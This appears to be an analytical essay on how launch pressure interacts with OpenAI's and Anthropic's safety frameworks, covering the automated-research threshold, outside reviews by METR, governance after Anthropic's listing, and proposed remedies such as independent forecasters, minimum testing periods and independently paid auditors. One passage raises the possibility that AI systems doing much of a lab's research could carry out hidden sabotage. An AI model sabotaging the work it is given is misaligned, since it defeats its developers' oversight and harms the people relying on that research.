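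The clause would let OpenAI reconsider its safeguards after a rival's launch, which is also when the company may be under pressure to move quickly. OpenAI declared its "code red" in December 2025 because Google had released a strong model. None of OpenAI's disputed launches is known to have relied on the clause. Its main effect so far may be that employees who want more time for testing have a weaker rule to cite.

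### Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and assessing the model again. As an exception, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed the threshold without similar protections.

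In the February rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For more dangerous future models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

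Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that can dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must hold its own back until it can make a strong case for safety. It must also wait if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models are handling them safely and it isn't yet handling its own as safely.

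Neither duty applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. The binding part of the policy is therefore missing in such a race, when managers are likely to feel the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it added a note to make clear that it might pause then.

The collective action argument is fairly strong when applied to a pause of a year, during which competitors could train several generations of models, but weaker when applied to a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and still released one of the most capable models available that September.

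On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed within a week.

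"Weakened" is accurate, because Anthropic replaced a mostly unconditional rule with a conditional one. But Anthropic published the February rewrite with its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair to that change. The statement's website acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as unusually safe and benefits from that reputation.

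The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the gates work. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signers included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), who campaigns for faster AI development. Some signers run AI companies, and people who agree that Anthropic is unsafe may disagree completely about what it should do instead.

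The wording of a safety policy is evidently a poor guide to what a company will do in a particular month. Anthropic's conduct since February has been mixed. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, though no outside rule required it to, but in August it declined to pause after an incident like the one that led OpenAI to pause. OpenAI cancelled a finished model in September, although its framework lets it relax its requirements.

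### A forecast that tightens a rule

Forecasts usually make a gate harder to respect, but a forecast alone can trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute to AI.

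Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, *effective compute*, which combines more computing with better algorithms, ordinarily grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

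In July 2026, Anthropic excluded from its threshold a case that had caused confusion. Suppose progress would have slowed from 12 points a year to 6 because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI keeps it at 12. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, yet the threshold isn't met. Anthropic wants to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may continue without accelerating. The exclusion is reasonable, although AI that does half of a company's research could create other risks, such as hidden sabotage, even at a steady pace.

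The words "or expect" matter because measurements come late. Suppose the pace of progress doubles, and a company needs three generations of models, each taking three months, to confirm it. By then, the company has made as much progress in nine months as it would have made in 18 at the old pace. A rule based on expectations can apply earlier, but only if the company is honest about what it expects.

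Anthropic's risk reports show how difficult that is. After the February report, METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. In the August report, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, it added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

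In its review, METR objected that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, not that Anthropic had released something dangerous. But the public waited almost twelve weeks for that correction, and Anthropic filed its prospectus in the meantime.

METR published the review on 5 November, with its own measurement of the acceleration. The next day Cotra, a METR researcher who hadn't worked on the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, a claim it based partly on a forecast.

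Crossing the threshold means that Anthropic now has, or soon expects to have, models to which its two duties to delay could apply, but it did not automatically trigger a pause. Either duty would take effect only with clear evidence about Anthropic's competitors, and OpenAI and Google are too close for it to claim confidently that it is alone. Anthropic also has to carry out a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and keeping logs of all critical AI development for other AI systems to check.

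Outside review is now compulsory when a risk report covers a model past this threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version. At least one independent reviewer must then see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so the first compulsory review might not appear until March, and Anthropic could easily release another model before then.

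The forecast tightened the rule, but it mainly brought forward disclosure and review. The prospectus probably helped, because a company that tells investors its business depends on AI accelerating research would find it awkward and legally risky to tell its safety reviewers that it expects no such acceleration.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

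Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but they don't have to. The law governing these corporations lets only shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, so people whom a model might harm can't sue under it unless they own enough stock. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. He also notes that Anthropic won't slow development on its own, although it has agreed to let outside evaluators work there.

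The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body.

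Shareholders who bought at the listing therefore can't outvote the founders to demand a faster release. The gates could still come under pressure from the founders' own wish to stay ahead, or from suppliers and lenders, whom Anthropic has to pay regardless of who controls the votes.

The trust has more influence over safety decisions when the company justifies them by pointing to its rivals. Normally, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report and tell the board and trust afterwards. If their main reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and trust must both approve the report. This is a useful safeguard against the argument most likely to weaken a safety requirement, but executives can avoid the extra step by concluding that the model is safe enough regardless of what rivals have released.

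Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for only about two weeks, so nobody has been able to run that test yet.

Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accidents. Such warnings can make a delay easier, because shareholders can't easily claim they weren't warned. But Anthropic's owners can lose at most what the company is worth, roughly $1.5 trillion at its listing. Other people would bear the rest of the harm from a catastrophe.

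### Changing the schedule

One remedy is to separate forecasters from the people who set targets. Forecasters whose bonuses don't depend on a launch lose nothing by saying it will be late. The planning-fallacy experiments suggest they would also be less optimistic than the team doing the work. METR and Epoch AI already publish independent forecasts or measurements of AI progress, but no leading developer has said publicly that it keeps its internal forecasters independent of the executives who order compute. A developer could also promise to use the same forecast for its compute orders, its statements to investors and its safety thresholds. Anthropic came close in November, though only after the two sets of statements had differed for months.

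Planners can also forecast from the record of similar projects instead of the details of the current one. Suppose a developer's last ten rounds of safety testing overran a six-week plan by 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 9 weeks. Eight of the ten finished within nine weeks, so a company that wants about an 80% chance of being on time should promise a release nine weeks after training ends. The British government has asked planners of large transport projects to make this kind of adjustment since 2004. The method works less well for AI, because new models need new tests and each developer has few past launches. Developers could use it now with records they presumably have, but none has published such records.

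A developer could also sign compute contracts that let it leave early or resell what it doesn't need. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are a large example. An exit right makes a late model less expensive, but it also encourages the developer to order more. The firm in the earlier example expects to need $50 billion, $100 billion or $250 billion of compute. If each unused unit costs it three times as much as a missing one, it should order $50 billion. If exit rights cut that cost by two-thirds, it should order $100 billion, and weak demand would then leave it with $50 billion of unwanted compute instead of none.

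A narrower clause might work better if it let the developer postpone some payments, for a fee, whenever a safety test delays a named model. The developer would have no reason to order much more, and would get extra time when it needed it. The published accounts of Anthropic's contracts mention financing and regulatory conditions but no clause of this kind.

Minimum testing periods would deal with schedule pressure more directly. If training ends three weeks late and the launch date stays the same, a planned six-week test shrinks to three. With a six-week minimum, the launch would have to move back. Managers who know this will leave more time when they promise a date. None of the three frameworks has such a minimum.

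Anthropic's first safety policy called for an assessment every three months. The company later found that this schedule pushed teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months in 2024. A minimum length for each test would not create a deadline, as a limit on the time between tests does. But the minimum could become the normal length, even for a model that needs more testing, as GPT-4 seems to have needed.

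A company that adopts a long minimum period alone would also lose sales to faster rivals. Governments could solve that problem by imposing the same period on every company, as the US government in effect did briefly when it asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to limit releases.

### Outside sign-off

Anthropic already lets outsiders examine some of its models and reports, but the terms vary. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit the published summary. Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In the later study of acceleration, METR controlled its own conclusions, although Anthropic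 withheld much of the evidence from readers.

These reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop a release. Anthropic's policy also lets the chief executive approve a risk report before the outside review is finished. The company says it wants to move the review earlier and may eventually require it.

Outside checks could help even when no deadline is involved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous requests, that nobody at the company had noticed. A gate that requires such a filter is ineffective if the filter isn't working and everyone believes it is.

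Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets deadlines for voluntary commitments that the companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the December deadline, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. Nothing announced so far lets an auditor block a model.

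An experiment in India suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) examines factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did.

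For a random group of plants in Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Judging whether an AI model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke, so an AI auditor would have more room to please a client. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as the White House agreement seems to allow, that auditor will have much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors who were chosen and paid by the plants and missed most of the violations.
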